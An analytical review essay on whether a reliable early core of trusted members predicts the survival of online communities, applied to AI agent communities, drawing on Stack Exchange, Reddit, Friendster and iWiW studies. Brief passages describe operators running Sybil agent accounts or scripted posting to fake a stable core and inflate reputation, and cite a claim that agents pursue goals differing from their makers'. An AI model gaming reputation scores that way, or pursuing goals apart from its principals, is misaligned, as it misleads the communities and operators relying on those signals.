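# Early trust and the survival of AI agent communities: does a reliable core predict persistence?

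## What reputation, a core and persistence mean here

Many online communities and markets depend on a reputation system to help strangers decide whom to deal with. A reputation system is a set of rules that turns reports or records of past conduct into a score. Some of these communities last for years and others close within months, and part of the difference may depend on who joins at the start. In *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities*, Vranić, Tomašević and colleagues (2022) studied Stack Exchange, a network of volunteer question-and-answer sites. They found that surviving communities had a more stable core of trusted members early on, and a higher average reputation, than matched communities that closed.

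It is unclear whether the same pattern holds among AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents now post on Moltbook, a social network made for them, and public registries list agents with ratings. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. Nobody appears to have measured the cores of agent communities in their first weeks and then tracked which communities survived, so any answer has to rely on evidence from related settings. That evidence may transfer badly, because trusted agents may not be independent of one another in the way that the trusted members of a human community mostly are. Forty trusted agents could be the products of forty firms or one program that a single operator started forty times, and outsiders often cannot check which.

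### What a reputation system does

*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) uses the auction site eBay as its main example. After a sale, buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1, and a running total appeared beside each screen name. Buyers used the totals to choose among sellers they had never met. Sellers knew that later buyers would see their totals, so they had a reason to ship what they had promised, even to a customer who would never return. Without the totals, buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, so they offer both a discounted price. Careful sellers refuse it and leave, until only the worst remain. Reputation could therefore help a community survive in two ways, by helping members choose better partners and by giving them a reason to behave better themselves.

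According to Resnick and colleagues, a reputation system works only if participants last long enough to expect future dealings, someone records and circulates feedback, and people act on it. The first condition is a problem among agents because an account is easy to drop. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) list it among the main strategic threats to reputation systems, along with attacks in which users create phantom feedback. These attacks usually rely on Sybil identities, which are many accounts that one operator controls and presents as independent. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that Sybil attacks remain possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

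The standard defence against whitewashing is to distrust every newcomer until they have, for instance, paid an entry fee or accepted worse terms for a period. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this an inherent social cost of cheap pseudonyms, since honest newcomers bear it too. A young community consists almost entirely of newcomers, so the burden is greatest in the weeks when a core has to form.

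Whitewashing also distorts average reputation. If eight members have a score of 10 and two cheats have a score of −10, the average is 6. If the cheats register again and start at 0, the average rises to 8, although nobody's conduct has improved. An average also hides how much evidence supports each score. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning how much observed conduct supports it. A perfect score after three jobs has the same level as a perfect score after three thousand, but lower maturity.

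### A core in a network of ten members

A core is a densely connected group of participants. The periphery is everyone else, and its members connect mainly to the core. Suppose a community has ten members, A to J, and two members are linked if they exchanged at least one message in the past month. Every pair among A, B, C and D is linked except C and D. The other six link mainly to these four: E to A and B, F to A and C, G to B, H to D, I to C and D, and J to A. The only link among the six is between G and H.

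| Pairs of members | Possible links | Actual links | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the core (A–D) | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Between core and periphery | 24 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Within the periphery (E–J) | 15 | 1 | 0.07 |

The densities fall from the top row to the bottom. This ordering is the formal condition for a hub-and-spoke structure in *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Gallagher, Young and Foucault Welles, 2020), and Vranić and colleagues used the same condition.

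Another way to find a core is the k-cores method, which looks for the largest set in which every member has at least k links to others in the set, and raises k until no such set exists. Applied to the ten members, it stops at k = 2 with a core of nine, everyone except J, whereas the previous method finds a core of four. When Gallagher and colleagues ran both methods on a large collection of real networks, the distance between the two divisions was typically about a third of the maximum possible. A statement that "the core was stable" therefore means little unless we know which method found the core.

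Core stability is the share of core members who are still in the core at a later date. If the core a month later consists of A, B, C and G, three of the original four remain and core stability is 75 per cent. Vranić and colleagues instead used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of members in both cores by the number in either. In this example it is three out of five, or 0.6. The Jaccard index alone cannot distinguish a core that has grown from one that has lost half its members. If the core grows from four members to eight and loses nobody, the index is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if the core shrinks to A and B. Core stability is 100 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

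Neither number measures reliability. A member enters the core by dealing with many others, whether or not those dealings go well, so their outcomes need a separate score. One operator could also run A, B, C and D as Sybil identities, have them message and praise each other every day, and never retire them. The community would then have a dense core, perfect core stability and a high average reputation, all of which depend on that operator's decision to stay.

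### What can persist

Persistence means that a community or market is still active after a stated period. It can take three forms. The platform persists while the site runs and accepts posts. The population persists while there are active members, old or new. Useful exchange persists while questions get good answers or paid work gets done.

In human communities, population and exchange tend to persist or fail together, since volunteers who get nothing from a site stop visiting it. Stack Exchange strengthened this link by reviewing its young sites on numbers of users and visits, questions per day, answers per question and the share of questions with an answer. Sites that failed the review could close. Survival in the Stack Exchange comparison therefore means that a site stayed open while subject to review on both population and exchange.

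The tie is looser among agents. An operator can schedule an agent to post every hour, and it will keep posting for as long as the operator pays for computing, whether or not anyone has a use for the posts. A registry can also grow without a working population. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a 2026 study of the ERC-8004 standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, found that most registered identities were placeholders. Conversely, every account might disappear and reappear under a new name while the same work continues. A stable core could plausibly predict one kind of persistence but not another, so researchers who report a result about survival have to specify which kind they mean.

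### What sort of member an AI agent is

An agent in a community is built around a base model, the trained language model that produces its text and decisions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that runs the model in a loop, in which the agent plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. The operator supplies instructions. A memory, usually stored outside the model, records earlier dealings. The account is the part that other members see, and a reputation score attaches to it.

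Easy entry is not new, since people can open second accounts too, but the work of keeping each account active used to limit how many they could run. Gatta and colleagues point out that operators can now automate creating, running and coordinating many identities.

An operator can duplicate a competent agent exactly, whereas a person who learns to answer physics questions cannot pass that skill to someone else overnight. The computing power to run the copies is still scarce, as Gurney and Morstatter (2026) stress in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, and their simulation shows that the number of members depends on how the rules treat copies. It had sixteen providers, sixteen exact copies of the providers' planning skill, and eight customers. The market had 40 participants when the rules treated each copy as a new supplier, and 24 when they treated the copies as licensed capacity of their original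 owners. Another version made each copy a successor that took on its source's standing commitment but not its balance or later history, and this also produced 40. The tasks, routes and completion times were identical in every version. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit reputation, which has to be settled before anyone can compute the average reputation of an agent community.

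Continuity is a harder problem than copying because it can fail without any visible change. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) observes that an agent may keep its individual history when its underlying model changes, though the new model may use that history differently. An account with a spotless record can therefore start to behave differently after an upgrade. Older methods for computing trust in peer-to-peer networks assume fairly stable identities and, according to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), do not directly address the replacement of an agent's code. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes tracking authority as well as memory, so that even if two copies hold identical memories, only the authorised successor counts as the continuation. Without some such rule, core stability measures only whether the same accounts stay in the core, and it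 could be 100 per cent even if operators replaced every base model there. Agents that run on the same base model also tend to have the same blind spots, so a core of nominally separate agents may fail all at once.

Members of Stack Exchange are volunteers with no obvious material gain, and Vranić and colleagues cite research on reputation as a main motive for staying productive. An AI agent takes part because its operator set it to. A reputation system's incentives must therefore work through the operator, who may care about the score or may find it easier to abandon the account.

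In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think this is too narrow. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to some human, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart as lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that holding humans liable will not be enough, because agents already make many decisions that no human reviews, and pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. Sanctions should therefore reach the agents themselves. If they are right, a score could discipline an agent directly, provided the agent's goals depend on keeping the account and the sanction reaches the right agent. Both conditions require identity records of a kind that *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) described as missing.

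### Association, prediction and cause

"A stable early core goes with survival" can mean three different things, and each needs its own data.

An association means that, in the cases examined, communities with stable cores survived more often than communities without them. To show an association, a researcher needs a set of communities with known outcomes, the same measure of the core in each, and enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. The Stack Exchange comparison had only four pairs of communities. If the core had nothing to do with survival, the survivor would still have the stronger core in all four pairs one time in sixteen.

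To test whether a stable early core predicts survival, the researcher has to fix the measure and the cut-off in advance, apply them to new communities while the outcome is still unknown, and count the wrong predictions. The sample should include every community that started, because matched pairs make the core look more predictive than it is. Suppose that 80 per cent of surviving communities have a stable early core, and so do 30 per cent of those that close. In a matched study, where half the communities survive by design, 73 per cent of the communities with a stable core survive. If only one new community in ten survives, the figure drops to 23 per cent. The core also has to predict survival better than simpler signals, such as the number of active members in the first month. In agent communities, operators who know that investors or users look for a stable core can manufacture one from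 Sybil identities.

A stable core causes persistence if a community would have lasted longer had someone made its core more stable. Observation alone rarely settles whether this is true. A popular topic may produce both the core and the survival, by attracting a steady stream of questions that keeps the experts interested and the site open. Or the core members may stay because they see the community doing well. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would randomly pick some of a group of similar young communities and change the core only in those, for instance by removing trusted members or guaranteeing them a place.

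Such experiments are hard to run on people but fairly easy to run on agents, because a researcher can save the state of an entire agent community and start it twice, once with its core and once without. However, repeated runs on one base model are not independent cases. From a hundred of them, a researcher may learn a lot about that model but little about communities whose members run on a different one.

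## The Stack Exchange comparison of surviving and closed communities

Vranić and colleagues studied real communities with separate members, but only eight communities in all. They looked for subjects on which Stack Exchange had hosted one site that closed and another that lasted. Astronomy, economics and literature each had a first site that closed within a year and a second that survived. For the fourth pair they compared Physics, which is still open, with a closed site called Theoretical Physics. The final version of their paper appeared in the journal *EPJ Data Science* in February 2023.

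Comparing sites on the same subject makes it less likely that the subject's popularity explains both the stable core and the survival. The comparison helps less if interest in the subject, or Stack Exchange's reach, grew between the first attempt and the second.

All eight sites had met the same entry requirements. For each one, a few users proposed sample questions, and others committed to taking part. The site then opened to those committed users for three weeks, and after that to everyone, in a trial period called the public beta. Stack Exchange could later graduate the site, leave it in beta or close it. Vranić and colleagues followed each site for its first 180 days, twice the minimum length of a beta. The closed sites were active for between 180 and 210 days, so this period covers nearly their whole life.

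| Site | Questions per day | Questions with an answer | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, survived | 11.76 | 93% | 2.74 |
| Theoretical Physics, closed | 1.93 | 83% | 1.64 |
| Economics, survived | 5.66 | 84% | 1.37 |
| Economics, closed | 2.04 | 68% | 1.25 |
| Literature, survived | 5.04 | 74% | 1.10 |
| Literature, closed | 1.77 | 79% | 1.65 |
| Astronomy, survived | 3.57 | 96% | 1.49 |
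| Astronomy, closed | 2.62 | 95% | 2.02 |

Over 180 days, these rates come to about 2,100 questions on Physics and 350 on Theoretical Physics, but only about 640 and 470 on the two astronomy sites. Vranić and colleagues conclude that such simple measures are poor guides to survival, and two of the columns support this. The closed literature site answered a larger share of its questions than the survivor did, and the closed astronomy site had more answers per question. But the survivor has more questions per day in all four pairs, and a cut-off of three questions a day, chosen with hindsight, sorts all eight sites correctly, so any more elaborate measure has to do better than this cut-off.

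### From posts to a core

Vranić and colleagues turned each site's records into networks of users. Two users have a link if, within a 30-day window, one of them answered or commented on the other's post or accepted the other's answer. A single comment produces the same link as fifty exchanges. The first network covers the first 30 days, and each later network starts one day after the previous one, giving 150 networks per site. Neighbouring networks share 29 of their 30 days, which makes for a smooth curve but far fewer than 150 separate observations, since only six separate 30-day periods fit into 180 days. Vranić and colleagues also tried windows of 10 and 60 days on the astronomy pair and saw the same broad differences between the two sites.

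To find the core of each network, the researchers used a two-block stochastic block model, which generates a network by putting every member into one of two blocks and then linking each pair of members with a probability that depends only on their blocks. The probabilities must rank in the same order as the densities in the earlier table of ten members. The researchers searched for the division into blocks that best accounts for the observed links, with a penalty for complicated descriptions.

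The ten-member community shows why this works. It had 15 links among 45 possible pairs. If every pair had the same one-in-three chance of a link, that exact network would be very improbable. It is about 600 times more probable if A, B, C and D form the core and the link probabilities are the three densities from the table. Vranić and colleagues ran the search 50 times on each real network and found nearly the same division each time. When they took the most active 10 per cent of users as the core, the patterns of links looked much the same.

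### Dynamic reputation step by step

The reputation score comes from a separate calculation, which Melnikov, Mazzara and colleagues (2018), in *Towards dynamic interaction-based reputation models*, designed on the assumption that people gain trust by interacting often and lose it by going quiet. Each question, answer or comment earns its author

I_n = I_b × (1 + α × (1 − 1/(A_n + 1))).

Here I_b is the basic value of one contribution, and A_n is the number of earlier contributions in an unbroken run. The weight α sets how much a run can add. Vranić and colleagues used I_b = 1 and α = 2. The first contribution in a run is worth 1, the second 2 and the third 2.33, and the value approaches 3 as the run continues.

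The user's total shrinks between contributions, and each new one adds to what remains:

T_n = T_(n−1) × β^Δ + I_n.

Δ is the time since the last contribution, divided by a fixed period t_a. The forgetting factor β is 0.96, so a score loses 4 per cent of its value in each period. If t_a is one day, a user who posts on three successive days has a score of 1 after the first post, 0.96 + 2 = 2.96 after the second, and 2.84 + 2.33 = 5.17 after the third. If a user with a score of 5 stops posting, the score falls to 1 after about 39 days (5 × 0.96^39 ≈ 1). Vranić and colleagues count anyone below 1 as inactive, reasoning that other members have by then forgotten that person's contributions.

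The journal article gives t_a as 2 in one passage and as 1 in another, but only 1 fits its statement that with β = 0.9 a score of 5 falls to 1 in less than 20 days. The formula gives 15 days with t_a = 1 and 31 days with t_a = 2. The article also refers to a one-day window elsewhere. The 2 may come from *Expressing Trust with Temporal Frequency of User Interaction in Online Communities* (Yashkina, Pinigin and colleagues, 2019), which reports its best results with that value on a different site.

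An account that posts once a day by script soon adds nearly 3 to its score with each post. The score also loses 4 per cent a day, and it stops rising when the daily loss equals the daily gain, at 3/(1 − 0.96) = 75. It reaches about 50 in the first month. A person who writes one excellent answer a week never builds up a run of activity, and their score peaks at about 4.

The figure of 75 assumes that posts exactly 24 hours apart form a run, which the article leaves unclear. If they do not, each post is worth only 1 and the limit is 25, though the operator could avoid this by posting every 23 hours. A script that posts once an hour raises the limit to close to 1,800.

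All of these posts could be nonsense, since neither formula measures quality. On Stack Exchange, voters and moderators would probably have stopped such an account early. A community of agents might have nobody doing that job, and its operators could run many copies of the account, each of which would raise the average.

### The results pair by pair

Clustering measures how often two people who both deal with a given member also deal with each other. If a member is linked to four people, those four form six possible pairs, and if three of the pairs are linked, the member's clustering is 0.5. Vranić and colleagues averaged this over all members and divided by the value expected in a random network with as many members and links. They measured connection within the core as the number of links between core members divided by the number of core members. They measured core stability with the Jaccard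 index and looked at how quickly it falls as the time between two networks grows.

| Measure | Physics | Economics | Literature | Astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Survivor higher throughout | Survivor higher after about day 50 | Survivor higher after about day 50 | Survivor higher after about day 50 |
| Links within the core | Survivor much higher throughout | Similar until day 50, then survivor twice as high | Survivor higher, but level by the end | Closed site higher until day 50, then survivor, level by the end |
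| Links from core to periphery | Survivor much higher | No difference | No difference | Closed site higher until day 50 |
| Core stability | Survivor higher | Survivor higher | Survivor higher, by the widest margin | Practically no difference |
| Mean reputation of active users | Survivor higher and steady | Survivor higher most of the time | Survivor higher most of the time | Irregular, with a second sudden rise |
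| Mean reputation in the core | Survivor higher, by the widest margin | Survivor higher | Survivor higher | Closed site higher early, then survivor |

The surviving Physics community is ahead of its closed counterpart on every measure, but the results for the other pairs are much less consistent. Vranić and colleagues conclude that surviving communities have stronger links between core and periphery, but they found no difference in economics or literature, so this finding depends mainly on Physics. They also conclude that the cores of surviving communities are more densely connected, although a few paragraphs earlier they write that connection within the core matters less than they had expected. The results for core stability and core reputation are more consistent, with the surviving community ahead in three pairs on each measure.

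Part of the difference in clustering may come from size. Suppose two communities have 100 and 400 members, each member has four links, and average clustering is 0.2 in both. Random networks of these sizes would have expected clustering of about 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by these values gives normalised clustering of 5 and 20, even though members' contacts are equally close-knit in both communities. Physics was by far the busiest of the eight sites, and it had the highest normalised clustering.

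Reputation was very unequal on every site. In every pair except astronomy, it was more unequal on the surviving site for most of the period, so a few heavy contributors could have raised the averages there, and the typical member may not have had a high score. Users with high scores mostly interacted with users who had low ones, as expected on a site where a small group answers questions from passing visitors.

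Astronomy is the exception on almost every measure. The closed site gained active users faster at first, and for 75 days it had more questions under discussion than the second site, which survived, at the same age. It also had more links within its core, more links from core to periphery and a higher core reputation during the early weeks. The early lead in core reputation conflicts with the article's statement that it was "always higher" in surviving communities. The closed site's number of active users then fell within two months, while the second site grew slowly and kept people coming back. Core stability, which the study's main conclusion relies on, barely differed between the two sites at any stage.

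Vranić and colleagues examined four more sites, without matching them in the same way. Mathematics and Mathematica, a site about the software, graduated early and, like Physics, had stable cores and high average reputation. Startups closed and resembled Theoretical Physics. Startup Business, the most informative of the four, also closed. It gained active users much faster than Physics and had a core of similar size, but its average reputation was as low as on the other closed sites, both overall and in the core.

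### Trust or activity

The obvious objection to the study is that its reputation score measures activity. When people stop posting, the score falls and the site closes. The higher scores among survivors may therefore show little more than that busy sites stay open.

Vranić and colleagues left votes out partly because their data gave each post's votes and each user's official reputation only as final totals, so they could not follow either from day to day. Fewer than 5 per cent of interactions were negative. Members also rate comments differently from answers, so a score that counted only well-received contributions would have missed many of the direct exchanges between users. They add that a young site needs constant contributions, so members who go quiet are, in a sense, failing to do their part.

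The first of these reasons is open to question, because Melnikov and colleagues had already reconstructed reputations on Stack Overflow, the programming site from which the network grew, using 33 million dated votes from its public records. The small share of negative interactions doesn't fully justify ignoring votes either, because a score without them treats an answer with thirty positive votes the same as an answer with none. Votes can be manipulated, though. *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) describes voting rings on Stack Overflow, in which groups of users repeatedly vote for each other's posts.

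Activity could still be a fair substitute for votes if the two ranked people alike. To test this, Melnikov and colleagues ranked 15,000 Stack Overflow users by the model and by the site's reputation scores, and measured how far apart each user's two positions were. On their scale, identical rankings score 1 and two random rankings would score about 0.67. Ranking users by their current model scores gave between 0.79 and 0.86, depending on the settings. Adding up each user's past scores gave about 0.88, but the average user's two positions still differed by about 1,800 places.

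The timing of posts therefore carries some information about votes, but the agreement depends on how fast scores decay. Yashkina and colleagues tried the model on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and got their best match, 0.95, with β = 1, at which scores never decay. With β = 0.9 the match fell below 0.6, worse than random rankings. Official reputation on these sites hardly ever falls, so a score that decays diverges from it. Vranić and colleagues included decay because they think trust fades when people are absent. That is reasonable, but it means the best evidence linking the model to votes comes from settings they did not use.

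They also chose β = 0.96 based on activity. The number of users with a score above 1 came closest to the number who had been active in the past 30 days when β was between 0.94 and 0.96.

The core and the reputation score are not independent evidence either. On the surviving physics, economics and literature sites, the correlation between a user's reputation and the number of people that user dealt with stayed above 0.85. A person who posts constantly will usually have both many links and a high score, so saying that the core had a high reputation adds little to saying that its members were very active.

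The astronomy pair offers a rough check on this. Multiplying questions per day by answers per question gives about 5.3 answers a day for both the closed site and the survivor. In the other three pairs, the survivor produced about two to ten times as many answers as the closed site. Core stability differed in those three pairs but not in astronomy, as we would expect if a stable core were mostly a by-product of a busy site. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only one pair and the surviving astronomy site did overtake the closed one on core reputation in the later months.

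Startup Business had many active users and still closed, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that a large number of active users is enough to keep a site open. Its low average score indicates that many people came and each did little, whereas on Physics the same people came back repeatedly. The score therefore measures something that a headcount would miss. Commitment would be a better name for it than trust, because it measures how regularly people return, not whether others were right to believe them.

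Among volunteers, commitment may be decent indirect evidence of reliability. Most people would not spend months answering questions every day on a site where their answers were unwelcome. The scripted account doesn't require that time, only money for computing. So even if the Stack Exchange pattern is real, the reason activity worked as a measure there may not apply to agents.

### How far the comparison supports a prediction

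Vranić and colleagues knew which sites had closed before they measured anything, and they did not then test a fixed rule on sites whose outcomes were still unknown. The four extra sites make the pattern more believable, but their outcomes were known too. The astronomy pair tied on core stability, and in the other three pairs the survivor had the more stable core. If core stability were unrelated to survival, all three pairs would still come out this way one time in eight. Vranić and colleagues acknowledge that suitable pairs are rare on Stack Exchange, so the evidence has to come from larger studies of other kinds of community.

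The four closures were also announced together. In *When a site grows quiet* (2012), Stack Overflow, the company behind the network, said it would shut six sites the following week, including Astronomy, Economics, Literature and Theoretical Physics, because it had been unable to bring them enough of an audience. Less than a year earlier, its *Does this site have a chance of succeeding* (2011) had assured members that a site could stay in beta for as long as it needed if real questions kept getting great answers.

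Stack Exchange became more lenient in 2015, about three years after the closures. It admitted that its old assumptions about small sites had been wrong, since many tiny ones had been giving useful answers for months or years. Under the new rules it would close a site in beta only if the site lacked both consistently helpful content and people to deal with spam and complaints. The surviving astronomy, economics and literature sites were second attempts, so Stack Exchange may have judged them more gently than the first ones. Astronomy had 3.57 questions a day, and the older criteria rated a site with fewer than five as needing work. Some of the difference between closed and surviving sites may come from this change of policy rather than from their members.

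Physics and Theoretical Physics are the worst-matched pair, although they show the largest differences. Vranić and colleagues think it safe to assume that the two sites drew similar people with similar interests, but two members of the closed site, Theoretical Physics, saw the sites as different. One wrote on the discussion board nForum that they regretted the closure because Physics had "lower average quality and lower level". The other, in a remark preserved on PhysicsOverflow, compared it to closing "a Jazz club for not being the same as a Madonna concert". These are the views of people who had lost their site, but a specialist forum would probably have fewer users and posts than a general one, however good its answers were, and both lower the scores in the study.

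The Theoretical Physics community also partly outlived its original site. Stack Exchange merged the site's content into Physics, and nearly two years later former members restarted the site independently as PhysicsOverflow, with all the old questions and answers. A study that records only whether the original site stayed open counts this as a failure.

Vranić and colleagues warn that network properties in the early phase "may lead to wrong conclusions" about whether a community will last. They were referring to the astronomy pair and, to some extent, economics. At 50 days old, the astronomy site that later closed had more users, a better-connected core and a higher core reputation than the one that survived. These measures matched the outcome only later, when the closed site was already losing its users. By then, a weak core may have been a symptom of the decline rather than an early warning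 of it.

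## Other studies of why online communities last or collapse

Eight communities are too few to establish a general pattern, but other researchers have followed thousands. Most online groups fail early. Kraut and Fiore (2014), in *The role of founders in building online groups*, cite a finding that 54 per cent of guilds, or teams of players, in the game World of Warcraft die within any six months. Cunha, Jurgens and colleagues (2019), in *Are All Successful Communities Alike?*, studied Reddit, a discussion site where any user can open a community. They found that only 5 per cent of the communities opened in 2014 attracted ten users within three months. They left out the rest because very small communities have hardly any network to measure, so their predictions apply only to communities that had already survived the stage when most fail.

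### Predicting survival from the first weeks

Kairam, Wang and Leskovec (2012), in *The Life and Death of Online Groups*, analysed several thousand social networks that people had built on the platform Ning. Their model predicted which groups would grow quickly, with over 79 per cent accuracy for the next two months and over 78 per cent for the next two years. They used a similar method to predict which groups would die within a year.

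But growth is a poor measure of survival. Cunha and colleagues compared the survival of Reddit communities with their growth, activity and share of users who came back each month, and found no correlation above 0.5.

Other studies also report accurate early predictions. Kennedy and Shamma (2016), in *How Content, Community, and Engagement Affect the Life Cycles of Online Photo Sharing Groups*, predicted the success or death of more than 170,000 groups on the photo site Flickr with over 82 per cent accuracy. *The Lifecycle and Cascade of WeChat Social Messaging Groups* (2015) reports strong predictions for chat groups from a single day of history. But a chat group's lifetime depends largely on its purpose. People who set one up for an event have little reason to keep it going afterwards, so its lifetime can be predictable even if the core has no effect on it.

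Two further studies looked more closely at networks. *The Impact of Social Network Structure on the Growth and Survival of Online Communities* (Tsugawa and Niida, 2019) studied Reddit communities that opened in the first half of 2013. *Sustainable Online Communities Exhibit Distinct Hierarchical Structures Across Scales of Size* (Dover, Goldenberg and Shapira, 2018) studied Tapuz, an Israeli site where users run their own forums.

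| Study | Communities | Measure of survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunha and colleagues | Reddit communities that reached a set size, from 10 to 100 users, within three months | Share of two years' posts and comments that came in the last three months | Ranks a longer-surviving community above a shorter-surviving one 72% of the time |
| Tsugawa and Niida | 1,226 Reddit communities in their second month, 926 in their sixth | Number of later months with at least one comment | Explains 17.5% of the variation from the second month, 24.5% from the sixth |
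| Dover and colleagues | 3,059 Tapuz communities with enough activity in their first 30 days | Which quarter of the size ranking a community falls in ten years later | Right for 38.6%, against 25.1% for a model based on early size |

Cunha and colleagues found survival the hardest kind of success to predict. Their predictions of whether a community would keep its users scored 84 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Communities did better on almost every measure, including survival, if a few users wrote most of the early posts and comments. They think a small committed group keeps a young community going until it has enough members to sustain itself. This agrees with what the Stack Exchange study found about commitment. The result doesn't show that the same people stayed, or that their contributions were any good.

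They also tested a set of measures closer to reputation, based on the early members' history elsewhere on Reddit: the votes they had received in the previous month, how active they had been and how long they had used the site. Using these measures alone, the model ranked pairs of communities correctly 63 per cent of the time. With measures of what members wrote, such as post length and word choice, it was correct 67 per cent of the time. A good record among early members may therefore help a little, but the test doesn't separate the effect of votes from that of experience.

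The measure of survival is also strange, because it compares each community with its own past. A community with ten posts a month for two years scores 12.5 per cent. Another with 1,000 posts a month in its first year and 100 a month in its second scores 2.3 per cent, although it ends with ten times as many posts a month as the first. Some of the communities that count as failures may have settled down after a burst of early interest.

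Tsugawa and Niida measured the core more directly, as the share of members in the largest clique, a group in which everyone has dealt with everyone else. Communities with a larger share tended to last longer, as in the Ning study. The relationship was clear in the sixth month but not statistically significant in the second. Similarly, in the astronomy pair on Stack Exchange, the core became informative only after several months. Tsugawa and Niida did not follow individual members, so their result concerns the size of the core and not its stability.

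Their other results seem to contradict the Stack Exchange comparison, in which Vranić and colleagues found higher clustering in the communities that survived. Communities whose networks were dense and highly clustered in the second month had shorter lives, and Cunha and colleagues also linked tight clustering to lower survival.

Size may explain much of the disagreement. A member with four contacts has dealt with 21 per cent of the others in a community of 20 but only 2 per cent in a community of 200, so networks become sparser as they grow. Raw clustering usually falls with size too, whereas the normalised clustering that Vranić and colleagues used tends to rise, so both results could arise if larger communities tend to last longer. Dover and Kelman (2017), in *Emergence of online communities*, provide some independent evidence that size matters early on. They found on seven platforms that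 activity rises sharply once a community passes a critical size.

Dover and colleagues dealt with the problem of size by looking at groups of different sizes within each community. They divided the network into overlapping circles, starting with cliques and then allowing members to be two, three or more steps apart, and calculated average clustering for each size of circle. Circles of up to about eight or ten people were equally close-knit in long-lived and short-lived communities, but larger circles were more close-knit in the communities that lasted. A tight inner group was apparently not enough for a community to last unless the people around it were also connected.

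Dover and colleagues tested their predictions by fitting a model to a random half of the communities and applying it to the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. This is a better test than Vranić and colleagues could make with four pairs. The model predicts a community's size, although Dover and colleagues call the result a forecast of survival, and it put more than three in five communities in the wrong quarter by size. Early structure gives some information about a community's distant future, but far too little for organisers to predict whether their own community will last.

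### How a community unravels

A community can collapse when one person's departure gives others less reason to stay. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) models this by assuming that each active friend is worth b to a user and that staying takes time and effort worth c. Users stay as long as the total benefit from their friends is greater than c, so each needs more than c/b active friends. When someone no longer has that many and leaves, their friends each lose an active friend, and some of them may leave too. The users who remain form a k-core, where k is the smallest whole number greater than c/b.

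Suppose, for example, that everyone in the ten-member community from earlier needs two active contacts. J has only one and leaves immediately, but the other nine can stay indefinitely. If B then leaves, E and G are each left with one contact, so they leave too. H's only two contacts were D and G, so H also leaves, despite never having dealt with B. The remaining five members, A, C, D, F and I, stay. If E had left instead of B, nobody else would have left.

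Departures do more damage when they happen together. If A leaves the group of nine, E and F follow and six members remain, but if A and B leave at the same time, everyone else eventually leaves too. Two people at the center of a community will seldom quit on the same day by chance. But if A and B were agents with the same operator, that operator could withdraw both at once, and the other members would eventually leave.

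An outside change can have the same effect even if no core member leaves first. Suppose a rival site opens, and people now need at least three contacts on the old site to find it worth their time. E to J all have fewer than three, so they leave. C and D then have only two contacts each, so they leave too. This leaves A and B with only each other, so the core has collapsed even though it started with five of its six possible links.

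Garcia and colleagues applied this model to real social networks, including Friendster, one of the first large ones, which lost most of its users and closed in 2011. They calculated how many friends each user would have to require, as a condition of staying, for a network to lose 80 per cent of its users. The number was about 10 for Facebook and the blogging site Livejournal, both successful, and more than 60 for Friendster and Orkut, another network in decline. The unsuccessful networks could apparently withstand much worse conditions than the successful ones, so Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network's structure cannot by itself explain why it collapsed.

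The comparison between Friendster and Livejournal is the most reliable part of the study, because the data on the other networks covered only samples of users. Even so, the friend lists may exaggerate Friendster's strength, because the Internet Archive copied them just before the site closed, and people can stay on a friend list long after they stop logging in.

Friendster's early members were also unusually close-knit. Garcia and colleagues divided the accounts into blocks of about ten million in order of registration, and found that the earliest blocks had the most links within them. Later users increasingly joined at the fringe, and before the site reached 80 million accounts, more than half of its newest users were in the less connected half of the network. Friendster collapsed despite its dense group of early members, although a block of ten million accounts is very different from the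 core of a young question-and-answer site.

Friendster's collapse followed changes to the site's interface, technical problems and the rise of Facebook. Garcia and colleagues simulated it by raising the number of friends that users needed to stay by six a month, starting from about three. The simulated decline closely matched the fall in Google searches for Friendster. However, they chose the starting number and the monthly increase to fit two points on that same search curve, so the match shows only that unravelling could have produced the decline.

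Török and Kertész (2017), in *Cascading collapse of online social networks*, had better data on the order in which people left. They studied iWiW, a Hungarian social network that had 3.5 million active users in 2010 and closed in 2014. They knew each user's friends and last login date, so they could calculate what share of a user's friends were still active when that user left. Among users with fewer than about 130 friends, the most common share was around 90 per cent. These users probably left for their own reasons, such as preferring Facebook. Among users with more friends, the most common share was about 45 per cent, which suggests that they stayed until roughly half of their friends had gone.

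In Török and Kertész's model of the collapse, people leave spontaneously at a rate that rises steadily as Facebook becomes more popular. They also leave, after an average delay of about two weeks, once the share of their friends who are still active falls below a personal threshold between 30 and 70 per cent. The model reproduced the actual decline well when each person paid attention to about ten close friends. Without the influence of friends, the simulated network kept far more of its users. Török and Kertész conclude that Facebook started the collapse and that departures among friends then accelerated it. They argue that by then, advertising to keep people on the site would have been useless.

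The 45 per cent figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. If someone with 200 friends leaves after half the site has gone, about half of those friends will already have left, even if nobody influenced anybody. Friends may also have moved to Facebook at the same time because they had similar tastes. The model makes influence plausible, but it doesn't rule out these explanations.

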